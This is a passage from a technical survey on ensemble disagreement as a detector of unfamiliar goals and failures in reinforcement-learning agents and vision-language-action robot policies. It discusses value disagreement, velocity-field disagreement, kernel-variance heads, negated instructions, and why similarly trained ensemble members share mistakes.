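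On the same benchmark, avoiding disagreement can reduce success on unseen goals. Yang and colleagues adapted a method from Ghasemipour and colleagues that subtracts disagreement from an action's value, and the resulting agent succeeded in only 43.1% of attempts at unseen goals. Strengthening the penalty raised success on familiar goals from 68.5% to 69.9% but cut success on unseen ones to 39.4%. A detector that stops the agent whenever disagreement is high could also reduce success, because it would block some goals that the agent could have reached.

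### Disagreement as the edge of competence

Value Disagreement Sampling instead treats high disagreement as a sign that a goal is moderately difficult for the agent. Before each episode, the method draws random candidate goals, computes how much the ensemble members disagree about each goal's value from the starting state, and picks one with probability proportional to that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues expect members to agree on high values for easy goals and on low values for goals far beyond the agent's ability. They expect the most disagreement about goals that the agent has only begun to reach. These goals are useful to practise because the agent sometimes succeeds but still has something to learn.

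Suppose that an episode lasts 50 steps and each step before the goal costs 1. Five members might value three goals as follows.

| Goal | Members' values | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | −4.2, −4.0, −3.9, −4.1, −3.8 | −4.0 | 0.14 |
| Edge | −12, −31, −48, −20, −44 | −31.0 | 13.7 |
| Far | −49.9, −49.7, −49.8, −49.8, −49.8 | −49.8 | 0.06 |

Choosing among these three goals, the method would pick the edge goal about 98.5% of the time. This is useful for selecting practice goals, but it makes the method a poor detector because the least reachable goal looks the most familiar. Any threshold low enough to flag the far goal would also flag the near one. If the edge and far goals are both unfamiliar, the detector ranks the edge goal above the near goal and the far goal below it, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

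As expected, Zhang and colleagues' maps of simulated mazes show almost even disagreement at the start of training, when the members had random weights. As the agent learned to reach places near its starting corner, the region of highest disagreement moved outwards with the boundary of what it could reach. The agent learned faster than one given random goals on most of 16 manipulation and maze tasks and on two navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. In the maze tests, three members worked as well as ten. These comparisons measure the speed of learning, and a rough ranking of goals may be enough to improve it.

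Tarbouriech, Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, separate uncertainty from difficulty. Their method, AdaGoal, considers only goals that the agent may be able to reach within a set number of steps, then picks the most uncertain one. They prove that this explores efficiently in small worlds where the agent can keep a table of states, and they connect the uncertainty to value disagreement for agents that use neural networks. AdaGoal is also a method for choosing practice goals, but the separation suggests that a detector could be improved by using the average value as well as the spread. In the example above, an average of −49.8 would be enough reason to stop before attempting the far goal. However, the reason would be that the agent expects to fail, which can also happen with a familiar goal.

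### When each reading holds

Ensemble members can agree on a low value for a goal because the agent has often failed to reach it, as with the point inside a wall. Every stored step towards the goal has a reward of −1 and leads to another state where the goal has not been reached, so the Bellman updates move all the members towards the same lowest value. With γ = 0.98 and no time limit, that value satisfies v = −1 + 0.98v, which gives v = −50. Low disagreement is correct here because the goal is familiar.

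Members can also agree about a distant goal that the agent has never tried. Their networks may generalize from other distant goals where the agent failed and all predict a value of about −50 for this one. The disagreement score is then as low as for a goal the agent has tried many times, so a detector would not flag the goal as unfamiliar.

It therefore matters whether the data include failures, and the two methods differ on this. In Value Disagreement Sampling, about one training step in five keeps its original goal, whether or not the agent reached it. In seven of GOAT's nine task groups, training replaces every original goal with a state that the agent did reach. Those groups have no failed attempts to push the values of distant goals toward the same minimum, so ensemble members can disagree more about them.

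This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the edge-of-competence reading. When Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 training samples by disagreement weight, goals further from the current state tended to get higher weights. But all these goals came from relabelling, so the agent had reached each of them from the state in question, and none was equivalent to the far goal in the example.

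The peak in disagreement at the edge of competence can be temporary. Suppose that a fixed policy reaches a goal in 10 steps half the time and otherwise fails to reach it within the 50 steps allowed. The average return is −30, and with enough data every member should learn a value close to −30. The members then agree on the value, even though the outcome of each attempt remains uncertain. During training, they disagree about such a goal because successes are still rare and the policy keeps changing. After training, that disagreement may remain only for goals with too few successes to estimate the value accurately.

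Low data density does not explain every case of high disagreement. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' line example, disagreement was high to the left of the gap, despite plenty of data there, because the route ahead was uncertain. In a goal-conditioned agent, such a gap could raise disagreement for every goal on its far side, including goals that look familiar when considered alone.

These cases suggest the following pattern for independently trained members.

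| Experience with the goal from this state | Likely disagreement | Would a detector be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Many successes | Low | Yes |
| A few successes, with the policy still changing | High | Yes, if few successes count as unfamiliar |
| Many attempts, all failures | Low | Yes, but the agent will probably fail |
| No attempts, but failures at similar goals | Low | No |
| No attempts, and nothing similar to settle the value | High if members generalize differently | Yes |
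| Good data near the start, but a gap on the route | High | Yes, if the detector should cover the whole route |

The density reading is most plausible when the dataset is fixed, contains few failures and covers the routes evenly. The edge-of-competence reading fits an agent that is still learning and keeps its failed attempts, in a setting where many goals share the lowest possible value. In both cases, the disagreement score depends on how tightly the data constrain the value, given how the ensemble members generalize, so neither the number of examples nor the difficulty of the goal is enough to predict it.

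### False short distances

The far goal in the example has a low value, so the agent has some warning that it will fail. It is more dangerous for the value function to estimate that an unfamiliar goal is close when it is actually far away. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) encountered this problem in *Search on the Replay Buffer* when they used value functions to plan. Their agent treats stored observations as points on a map and connects two points if its value function estimates that they are only a few steps apart. It searches for the shortest chain of points to the goal and travels to each point in turn.

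With 1,000 stored observations, the search considers about a million ordered pairs, many of which never occurred together in training. If one estimate in 10,000 were falsely short, the map would contain about 100 false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call "wormholes". A search for the shortest route tends to find them because they make a route look shorter than any real one.

To suppress these errors, they trained three value functions with separate weights on the same data and combined their distance estimates. Suppose two points are 15 steps apart and the three functions estimate 2, 14 and 15 steps. The map connects points estimated to be less than three steps apart, so the first function alone would create a false connection. Using either the average estimate, 10.3, or the largest, 15, would prevent this. In tests with camera images from simulated houses, the ensemble raised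 success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

Planning with the average estimate worked about as well as planning with the largest, so the planner did not need a disagreement score, but it did need members that made different mistakes. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried to save computation by sharing the image-processing layers, the members' errors became highly correlated and the false shortcuts returned. In a detector, the separate members' estimates of 2, 14 and 15 steps would have produced a high disagreement score of 5.9 steps, but the score would have been zero if every member had estimated 2.

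One of their tests comes close to measuring detection. They ranked goals by estimated distance and checked how well the ranking separated goals the agent reached from goals it didn't. Their estimates did 22% better than those of an earlier planning method on the area under the precision–recall curve, which serves a similar purpose to AUROC. Repeating the test with the members' standard deviation instead of distance would show how well disagreement predicts failure. Labelling the same pairs by whether training had covered them would show how well disagreement detects unfamiliar goals.

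## Disagreement between instruction-conditioned policies

Many instruction-conditioned robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and have no value function, so an ensemble of them has only actions to compare. Most are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and produce a short sequence of movements. A goal has one correct value in a given state under a given policy, but there may be several correct ways to reach it, such as two routes around a table. Ensemble members can therefore disagree about how to move even when the goal is familiar.

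### When several actions are right

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that can reach its goal by going either way around a circle. The demonstrations include both routes. The ensemble members' actions varied little on the paths, where only one direction makes sense, and varied widely far from them. They also varied widely at the fork, because some members went clockwise and others counterclockwise. A detector based on the spread of actions would stop the robot there, although the data cover the fork well and both choices are right.

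A standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't fully solve this. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out the usual split of an action's total variance:

Var(a) = average of Var(a | member) + variance of E(a | member).

The variance of an ensemble's actions is the sum of two terms. The first is how much each member's own actions vary, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much the members' average actions differ, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an agent can pass a table on the left (−1), pass it on the right (+1) or drive into it (0). If two members each go left or right with equal probability, both have an average action of 0, so the epistemic term is correctly 0. But adding a third member that always drives into the table leaves the term at 0, because that member's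 average action is also 0, even though it never does what the others do. Detecting this difference requires a score that compares the members' whole action distributions.

### From mutual information to velocity fields

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derive such a score from mutual information. In an ensemble, this is the amount that an observer would learn, on average, about which member is acting by seeing one of its actions. If the M members have action distributions p₁ to p_M for the same observation and instruction, and p̄ is the average of those distributions, then

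I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an action is. The formula takes the unpredictability of the ensemble as a whole and subtracts the part that each member has on its own. The table applies it to two members at the table.

| Member 1 goes left | Member 2 goes left | Chance that one action from each differs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
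| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

A detector that compared single actions would raise many false alarms in the second row. Mutual information is zero there because the members have the same distribution.

Robot policies of this kind can generate actions, but they give no easy way to calculate the entropy of the distribution that the actions come from. The next step therefore replaces mutual information with something easier to compute. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as p produces actions that are improbable under q. Mutual information equals the average of KL(pᵢ‖p̄) over the members. The divergence from an average of several distributions can't exceed the average of the divergences from each of them, so

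I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ).

This bound only requires comparing members in pairs, but it is loose. For the third row of the table, the bound is 1.27 bits, while the true value is 0.53. For the last row, the bound is infinite, although mutual information between two members can never exceed 1 bit. A score based on the bound will therefore exaggerate strong disagreement and may rank some cases differently than mutual information would.

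The last step relies on flow matching, the method these policies use to generate actions. The policy starts with random numbers and gradually changes them until they form an action. If a robot plans 50 time steps with seven numbers each, the policy has 350 numbers to change. At every stage, a neural network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which each number should change. The stage s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), in ten steps of 0.1 in these experiments.

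To train the network, developers take a demonstrated action x₁ and random noise x₀, mix them as x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁, and train the network to output x₁ − x₀, the velocity that leads straight from the noise to the action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so one policy can represent both ways around a table. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) had made the same case for diffusion, a closely related method.

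Römer and colleagues prove that the velocities are enough to calculate the KL divergence:

KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] · E‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖² ds.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two members' velocities, and E averages over the points x_s that member 1 passes through on its way to an action. The proof requires exact velocities, which a trained network only approximates. To compute velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the method

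1. draws several samples of noise and lets member 1 turn them into actions,
2. asks at each of the ten stages what velocity member 2 would have given at the same point,
3. squares the difference, multiplies it by s/(1 − s) and averages over samples and stages,
4. repeats this along member 2's path and averages the two results.

(With two members this average is twice the bound above, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

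Suppose an action is a single number. Member 1's actions follow a normal distribution around 0 and member 2's around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact KL divergence is 2²/2 = 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Halfway through, at s = 0.5, the velocities differ by 2 and the weight is 1, so that stage contributes 4. At s = 0.9, the velocities differ by only 0.24, but the weight is 9, so the contribution is about 0.54. Averaging all ten stages gives 1.99, close to the exact answer. If both standard deviations were 0.5, the divergence would be 8, because the same gap between mean actions produces a larger divergence when each policy's actions vary less.

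Comparing whole distributions helps only if each member keeps the alternatives shown in the demonstrations. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that a standard diffusion policy can lose an alternative during training even when the demonstrations are balanced. If one member has kept only the left route at a familiar fork and another only the right, both VFD and the spread of actions are high there.

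### Detecting failures

Training several large robot policies from scratch would be very expensive, so Römer and colleagues take one pretrained model and fine-tune it twice on the same data in different random orders. This ensemble is narrower than a deep ensemble, whose members also start from different weights.

They tested whether VFD could warn of failure while a robot was acting. They set an alarm threshold using successful runs without disturbances, and the detector flagged a run as soon as its score crossed that threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

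| Test | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | VFD balanced accuracy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Real robot | 60% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Push-T is a simulated game of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, with no instructions. Its test situations came from the same distribution as the training data. LIBERO-Plus takes simulated household tasks and changes conditions such as the camera, lighting and object layout. The policy was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with 550 million parameters. About half of the 1,800 test runs succeeded.

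On LIBERO-Plus, two detectors based only on unfamiliar observations flagged 99% of failures but also more than 60% of successes. The policy succeeded in many new scenes, and disagreement was better at distinguishing those from the scenes where the policy failed.

LIBERO-Plus also includes changed instructions, the disturbance most relevant to unfamiliar goals. SmolVLA's success rate was 6% with changed instructions, compared with 79% on the undisturbed tasks. Römer and colleagues left changed instructions out of the failure-detection test because there were too few successes to compare with the failures, so the 0.79 from that test does not measure detection under changed instructions.

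In the real-robot test, an arm learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on others, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it. The researchers then kept the training instructions but added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background. The arm succeeded in 85 of 152 recorded runs. VFD did well on the two bowl tasks, with balanced accuracies of 0.78 and 0.81, but flagged only 30% of failures on the drawer task.

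The detector was also slow. When it caught a failure on the real robot, it raised the alarm on average 51% of the way through the task's longest run. The best alternative, which looked for unfamiliar observations, averaged 14% but raised far more false alarms. An alarm halfway through may be too late if the robot has already picked up the wrong object.

Using four ensemble members instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 0.73 to 0.78. It also increased the extra computation time per planned sequence of actions from 89 to 251 milliseconds, on top of the policy's own 170.

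One of their experiments did vary the instruction. They wrote five versions of each of ten instructions, ranging in one case from the original "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". As the wording moved further from the original, success fell and VFD rose, more consistently than any other score they compared. This trend across five levels of wording doesn't show how often VFD would detect a single reworded instruction.

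### Changing the instruction

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the detector directly in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained pairs of SmolVLA policies on all 379 demonstrations of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. They then changed the instruction, the images, the scene or the robot's position, and measured how well VFD distinguished changed inputs from unchanged ones within the same task.

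One version of the test scored the starting scene without letting the robot move. The other changed the input at step 100 of a run and compared the next 50 steps with the same steps of an undisturbed run. The AUROC labels record whether the input had changed, not whether the robot failed.

For comparison, Keller and colleagues built detectors that need only one policy, which they call kernel-variance heads. A policy turns its inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that it uses internally. A head stores the embeddings of the training demonstrations and measures how well they cover a new one, z, using the variance formula of a Gaussian process:

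variance(z) = k(z,z) − k(z,Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z,z).

Z is the set of stored embeddings, k is a measure of similarity, K is the table of similarities among the stored embeddings, and λ is a small constant. If there is only one stored embedding and similarity falls off as a bell curve, the variance is close to 0 at that embedding, 0.63 one curve width away, and 0.98 two widths away. The formula contains no actions, so a head measures coverage, whereas VFD measures whether two trained policies act differently.

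The heads take different embeddings as input. The simplest uses only the instruction embedding. KV-CTX uses the model's combined embedding of the images, instruction and robot position, and KV-DEC uses embeddings from a layer just before the action output. The table gives AUROCs for changes to the instruction.

| When | Change | Instruction only | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
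| Start | Strong paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Start | Synonyms for all object words | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Start | One typo, not in an object word | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Start | Pronouns instead of object names | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Start | German translation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Start | Another task's instruction, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
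| During | Strong paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| During | Switch to another task's instruction | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| During | Negation ("do not") | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Disagreement did well on most rows. The most encouraging result is for instructions taken from another task, where only the combination of sentence and scene is new. VFD reached 0.97 there, while the instruction-only head performed at chance.

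The alarms for new wording were often justified too. In a related test, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 79% with the original instructions to 27% with synonyms and 13% with strong paraphrases, because it had not learned to treat the phrases as equivalent.

VFD was weaker on many visual changes. At the start of an episode, its AUROC was 0.69 when the target object was 10 cm outside its usual region, 0.60 when something hid most of the target from the main camera, and 0.59 with mild noise on the images. Across all 17 changes to the starting scene, VFD averaged 0.80, KV-CTX 0.81 and KV-DEC 0.86.

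The evidence is limited to one architecture in one simulator, with two ensemble members and three training seeds. The tests during execution used only two starting positions per task. Small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### The negated instruction

VFD detected a typo better (AUROC 0.82) than a negation (0.63), even though a typo leaves the goal unchanged and "do not" reverses it. The two figures come from different versions of the test, but timing can't explain much of the gap, since VFD still detected a strong paraphrase during execution with an AUROC of 0.90.

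The instruction-only head scored 1.00 on the negation, so the text was new to the model. It also scored 1.00 on the typo and the synonyms, so it can't distinguish a reversed goal from a harmless rewording. The signal for the negation weakened at each stage closer to the action. A head that took the instruction as input after the model had mixed it with the images scored 0.90, KV-CTX scored 0.83, KV-DEC scored 0.78, and the disagreement between the two policies scored 0.63. The drop was much smaller for the strong paraphrase, from 1.00 to 0.90.

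Keller and colleagues don't report what the robot did after the negation. The most likely explanation is that both policies mostly ignored the "do not" and continued the original task, though this is only an inference. None of the ten LIBERO-10 instructions contains a negation, so policies that ignore those words still fit the demonstrations, and two such policies will disagree little. Both policies may instead have changed their behaviour in the same way, which would also keep VFD low. It is less plausible that the robot continued a movement it had already begun, because VFD reached 0.92 when the instruction was switched to another task's at the same step.

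Evidence from other models fits the first explanation. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three vision-language-action models using only positive instructions, then tested the models on instructions with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate".

| Model | Success on positive instructions | Success on negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
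| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| π₀ | 68.2% | 15.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 92.8% | 2.6% |

π₀.₅ succeeded on 88.6% of negated instructions when its training data included demonstrations of them, so it was capable of following them. The robots did not necessarily do the forbidden thing each time they failed, and the study did not use ensembles.

Another of its experiments suggests why a model might ignore "do not". When the researchers prevented the image-processing part of the model from reading the instruction, the actions for a permitted object and a forbidden one became almost identical. Blocking the action generator's direct access to the text had little effect in the model's deeper layers. Language therefore seems to steer the robot mainly by changing how the model processes the image. If so, "do not pick up the soup" may highlight the soup much as "pick up the soup" does.

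This miss is especially serious for a safeguard because the two policies are confident and similar, yet both are probably heading for the thing the user just told the robot to leave alone. Adding a third or fourth member would help only if it interpreted the negation differently, and members trained alike might all fail to do so.

### How much is just counting demonstrations?

VFD is known partly for its task-level calibration, which measures whether tasks with more disagreement have lower success rates. A correlation of 1 means that success always falls as disagreement rises. Römer and colleagues reported correlations of 0.71 for SmolVLA and 0.53 and 0.44 for two larger models. Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment and got 0.75.

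They then added a simple control that ignores the robot's inputs and just counts how many demonstrations of each task the policy has trained on. It scored 0.82. In this experiment, the policies began with demonstrations of three of the ten tasks and none of the other seven, and they almost always failed at the seven. Any score that recognizes which tasks were in the training data will look well calibrated. (A count isn't a practical detector, because nobody can look up the number of demonstrations for a goal that matches no known task.)

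Predicting which attempts at the same task will fail is harder, and a count doesn't help because it is the same for every attempt. After the policies had received some demonstrations of the other tasks, the AUROC for this prediction was 0.55 for VFD (95% interval 0.51 to 0.60) and 0.61 for KV-DEC.

The benchmark is part of the difficulty. About 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed before the run could predict. The starting positions within a task are also very similar. When Keller and colleagues varied them more, by changing the wording, lighting or camera images, VFD's AUROC for predicting failure within a task rose to 0.75 and KV-DEC's to 0.79.

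Changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce the success rate more, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.79 for VFD and the two heads. But some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others reduced it by about 40 points even though KV-DEC detected them only moderately well.

This control matters less for Römer and colleagues' failure-detection results because each task had its own threshold. A score that depended only on the task could not have separated failures from successes within that task.

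### Asking for help

A detector is useful only if stopping leads to a better outcome. Keller and colleagues simulated this by handing the most uncertain cases to a stronger policy, the supervisor, before the robot moved. They scored each detector by how much these handovers improved performance, on a scale where choosing cases at random scores 0 and choosing them with perfect hindsight scores 1. The score combines results over every possible number of cases handed over.

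| Score | All tasks together | Within a task, standard scenes | Within a task, changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| KV-CTX | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| KV-DEC | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Count of demonstrations | 0.52 | – | – |

The count again did as well as anything else when all tasks were pooled. Within a single task, the scores were of little use on the standard scenes but much more useful on changed inputs.

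However, the supervisor in the last column had trained on the same kinds of change, including paraphrases and a blank image from the wrist camera. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded in 50% of runs and the original policy in none. When a moved camera hurt both policies about equally, handing the case to the supervisor helped little, no matter how well the detector recognized the change. Few real users will have a supervisor trained on exactly the goals that are unfamiliar to their robot. A person could act as supervisor, but the experiment did not include a human supervisor or any handover partway through a task.

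### One policy or two

In most of these comparisons, KV-DEC did slightly better than VFD and KV-CTX did about as well, and neither needs a second policy. Scoring 500 starting scenes on a graphics processor took 38.8 minutes with VFD, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 0.8 with KV-CTX. Over 15 rounds in which the robot requested new demonstrations and retrained, VFD added about 15 hours, mostly for training the second policy, while KV-CTX added about 15 minutes. Final success was 61.9% with VFD and 65.7% with KV-CTX, compared with 54.7% when demonstrations were chosen at random, though three seeds are too few to rank VFD and KV-CTX.

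Scoring with VFD can take less time than the 38.8 minutes suggest, because that figure comes from the full calculation along both members' paths. For failure detection, Römer and colleagues followed only the acting policy's path. Checking the other member's velocity there at a single stage, for a single noise sample, added 32 milliseconds to each planned sequence instead of 89, and balanced accuracy on the real robot fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. Replacing the second policy with a copy of the first with randomly perturbed weights gave a balanced accuracy of 0.68 and required no extra training. They tested these shortcuts on failures with familiar instructions, so it is unknown how well the shortcuts detect an unfamiliar instruction.

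The heads depend on the policy giving different embeddings to inputs that call for different actions. If training has taught the model to represent a new instruction almost the same way as a familiar one, a head will treat the new one as covered. When the robot's reported position was wrong by 3 cm, KV-CTX had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.62 for VFD and 1.00 for a head that read only the position.

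Running several heads together could help locate a problem. For the negated instruction, the instruction-only head would raise an alarm while VFD stayed fairly low, and that combination might itself be a reason to check with the user. The same combination would also occur for some harmless rewordings, such as a typo on which the two policies happened to agree, so the robot would have to ask about those too.

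## Why members can agree and all be wrong

An ensemble can flag a goal only if its members treat it differently. The two robot policies that barely disagreed about "do not" were probably making the same mistake, and there is a general argument that members trained alike will often share mistakes.

1. All the members fit the same training data.
2. Where the data leave the answer open, a member's output depends on inductive bias and chance.
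3. The members have the same architecture, optimizer and loss function, and often the same pretrained weights, so their inductive bias is nearly the same. Only chance separates them.
4. Disagreement about an unfamiliar goal therefore reflects the influence of chance. If the shared bias settles the answer, the members agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

Agreement about an unfamiliar goal is therefore weak evidence that the members have read it correctly. Suppose a goal has two possible readings and each of five members picks the wrong one 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in only 1.4% of cases. If a shared bias determines every member's choice, they always agree and are wrong in 30% of cases, the same rate as a single member, so their agreement gives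 no information about whether the reading is correct.

The first premise is true by design, and the second is nearly true by definition. The third is more doubtful, because chance could have a large effect even when members share everything else.

### Two features that always match

A model with only two weights shows how small the effect of chance can be. Suppose an agent must turn towards a goal, and each goal has a colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and a place (1 for right, −1 for left). The model's output is

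f = w₁ × colour + w₂ × place,

where 1 means a right turn and −1 a left turn. The training data contain a red goal on the right, (1, 1), with the label 1, and a blue goal on the left, (−1, −1), with the label −1. Both examples impose the same condition, w₁ + w₂ = 1, and leave open how much of the total belongs to colour and how much to place.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the matching feature. Colour and place are equal in both examples, so every update adds the same amount to both weights. Suppose the weights start at 0.01 and −0.02, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update adds 0.202 to each weight, giving 0.212 and 0.182. The weights eventually settle at 0.515 and 0.485, still 0.03 apart.

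For a red goal on the left, (1, −1), the output is w₁ − w₂, which stays at its starting value of 0.03 however long training lasts. Across an ensemble whose starting weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, this output has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, so every member outputs roughly 0. The correct output is −1 if the agent should go by place and 1 if it should go by colour. In either case, every member is off by about 1, even though the members barely disagree.

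Young proves the general rule for linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit those examples exactly:

variance of the members' outputs = α²‖Px‖².

Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and Px is the part of the input x that points in directions missing from the training data. The two training points lie on one line, so they count as a single example. For (1, −1), Px is the whole input, with a squared length of 2, so the variance is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. Raising α to 1 would increase the spread from 0.014 to 1.4 with the same data. In Young's simulations, with 60 features, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula was typically within 2% of the measured variance.

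The formula gives zero for any input on the line through the training points, even a distant one such as (3, 3). All the members output 3 there. If the correct output is still 1, an ordinary right turn, they are all wrong without disagreeing.

If the two features are equally strong and the agent acts only on the sign of the output, about half the members would turn left for the red goal on the left and half would turn right. Comparing their turns would then reveal a disagreement that is hard to see in the raw outputs. But suppose the camera makes colour twice as prominent, so that the training inputs are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Starting from small weights, gradient descent now ends near w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, because the larger feature gets larger updates. For a red goal on the left, (2, −1), the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with a spread of only 0.018, so practically every member turns right,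 away from the goal. Colour gets more weight because of the scale of the inputs, which is the same for every member, even though the labels fit both features equally well.

Disagreement can also vanish because the members all learn to hedge. Young trained eight small networks on a version of the hidden-bit problem in which the bit determines the outcome with 90% reliability. The networks had to predict the outcome across many simulated cases with no information about the bit, so their best answer was 50%. During training, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty properly, half the members would have answered 10% and half 90%. Because the trained networks all answered about 50%, their disagreement score could not be used to tell this problem from a coin toss.

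### A shared goal encoder

In the linear example, a little disagreement remains. A shared encoder can remove even that. Many agents first pass the goal through an encoder, a network that turns a sentence or picture into a list of numbers, and to save computation several members may use the same one. Call the encoder φ and let member i compute fᵢ(s, φ(g)). If the encoder gives a new goal the same numbers as an old one, then for every member

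fᵢ(s, φ(new goal)) = fᵢ(s, φ(old goal)).

The new goal gets the same disagreement score as the old one, which is low if the old goal is familiar in that state. Adding members or making the rest of their networks more varied does not help, because the information that distinguishes the goals is lost before any member receives it.

Near matches have almost the same effect. Suppose the encodings of the new and old goals are a distance δ apart, and no member's output changes by more than L per unit of distance. The two disagreement scores then differ by at most Lδ. With L = 5 and δ = 0.01, the new goal's score can be at most 0.05 above the old one's.

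*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* introduced the term "feature collapse" for when different inputs end up with similar internal representations. Training often does not require an encoder to distinguish two goals. If every mug in the demonstrations was red, an encoder can discard colour without doing worse on the training data, and it may then give "the blue mug" the same encoding as "the red mug".

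Separate encoders solve the problem only if they don't merge the same goals. Members that each fine-tune a copy of one pretrained encoder start out merging the same goals. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) note in *Asymmetric Duos* that such members tend to settle in the same "loss basin", a connected region of weight settings with low error. Ensembling them therefore brings smaller gains than ensembling networks trained from scratch. The pairs of robot policies that Römer and colleagues fine-tuned from a single model may have this limitation.

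### How much members differ in practice

Real networks are much more flexible than the two-weight model, and chance can lead them to quite different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights with snapshots from a single training run. The separately trained networks were similarly accurate but made different predictions, while the snapshots made similar predictions. The researchers then showed photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained on animals and vehicles. The divergence between members' predictions on these unfamiliar images was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots from one run. The starting weights contributed more to the differences than the data order did.

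This is good evidence against the strongest form of the third premise. The premise is still the usual explanation of why deep ensembles work, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that across several tasks, randomness in training caused more of the measured uncertainty than the choice of training data did, so a deep ensemble captures the larger part even though its members all see the same data.

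But networks can differ without making independent mistakes. Fort and colleagues calculated how often two classifiers would disagree if their mistakes were independent. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate over ten categories would disagree on about 19% of images. One would be right and the other wrong on 18%, and both would be wrong in different ways on a further 0.9%. The trained networks disagreed less often than this limit, so their mistakes coincided more often than independent mistakes would.

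The clearest example of both effects is a study of the language model BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and training data, and differed only in the data order and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

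The researchers then tested the runs on sentence pairs designed to defeat simple shortcuts, such as assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. In the pairs below, the second sentence does not follow.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
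| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Each accuracy is measured over many sentence pairs of one type. In the first two rows, accuracy varied widely by chance between runs, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights, so an ensemble would often have contained members that disagreed. In the last two rows, all 100 runs took the shortcut nearly every time, so the members of any ensemble drawn from them would almost always have agreed on the wrong answer.

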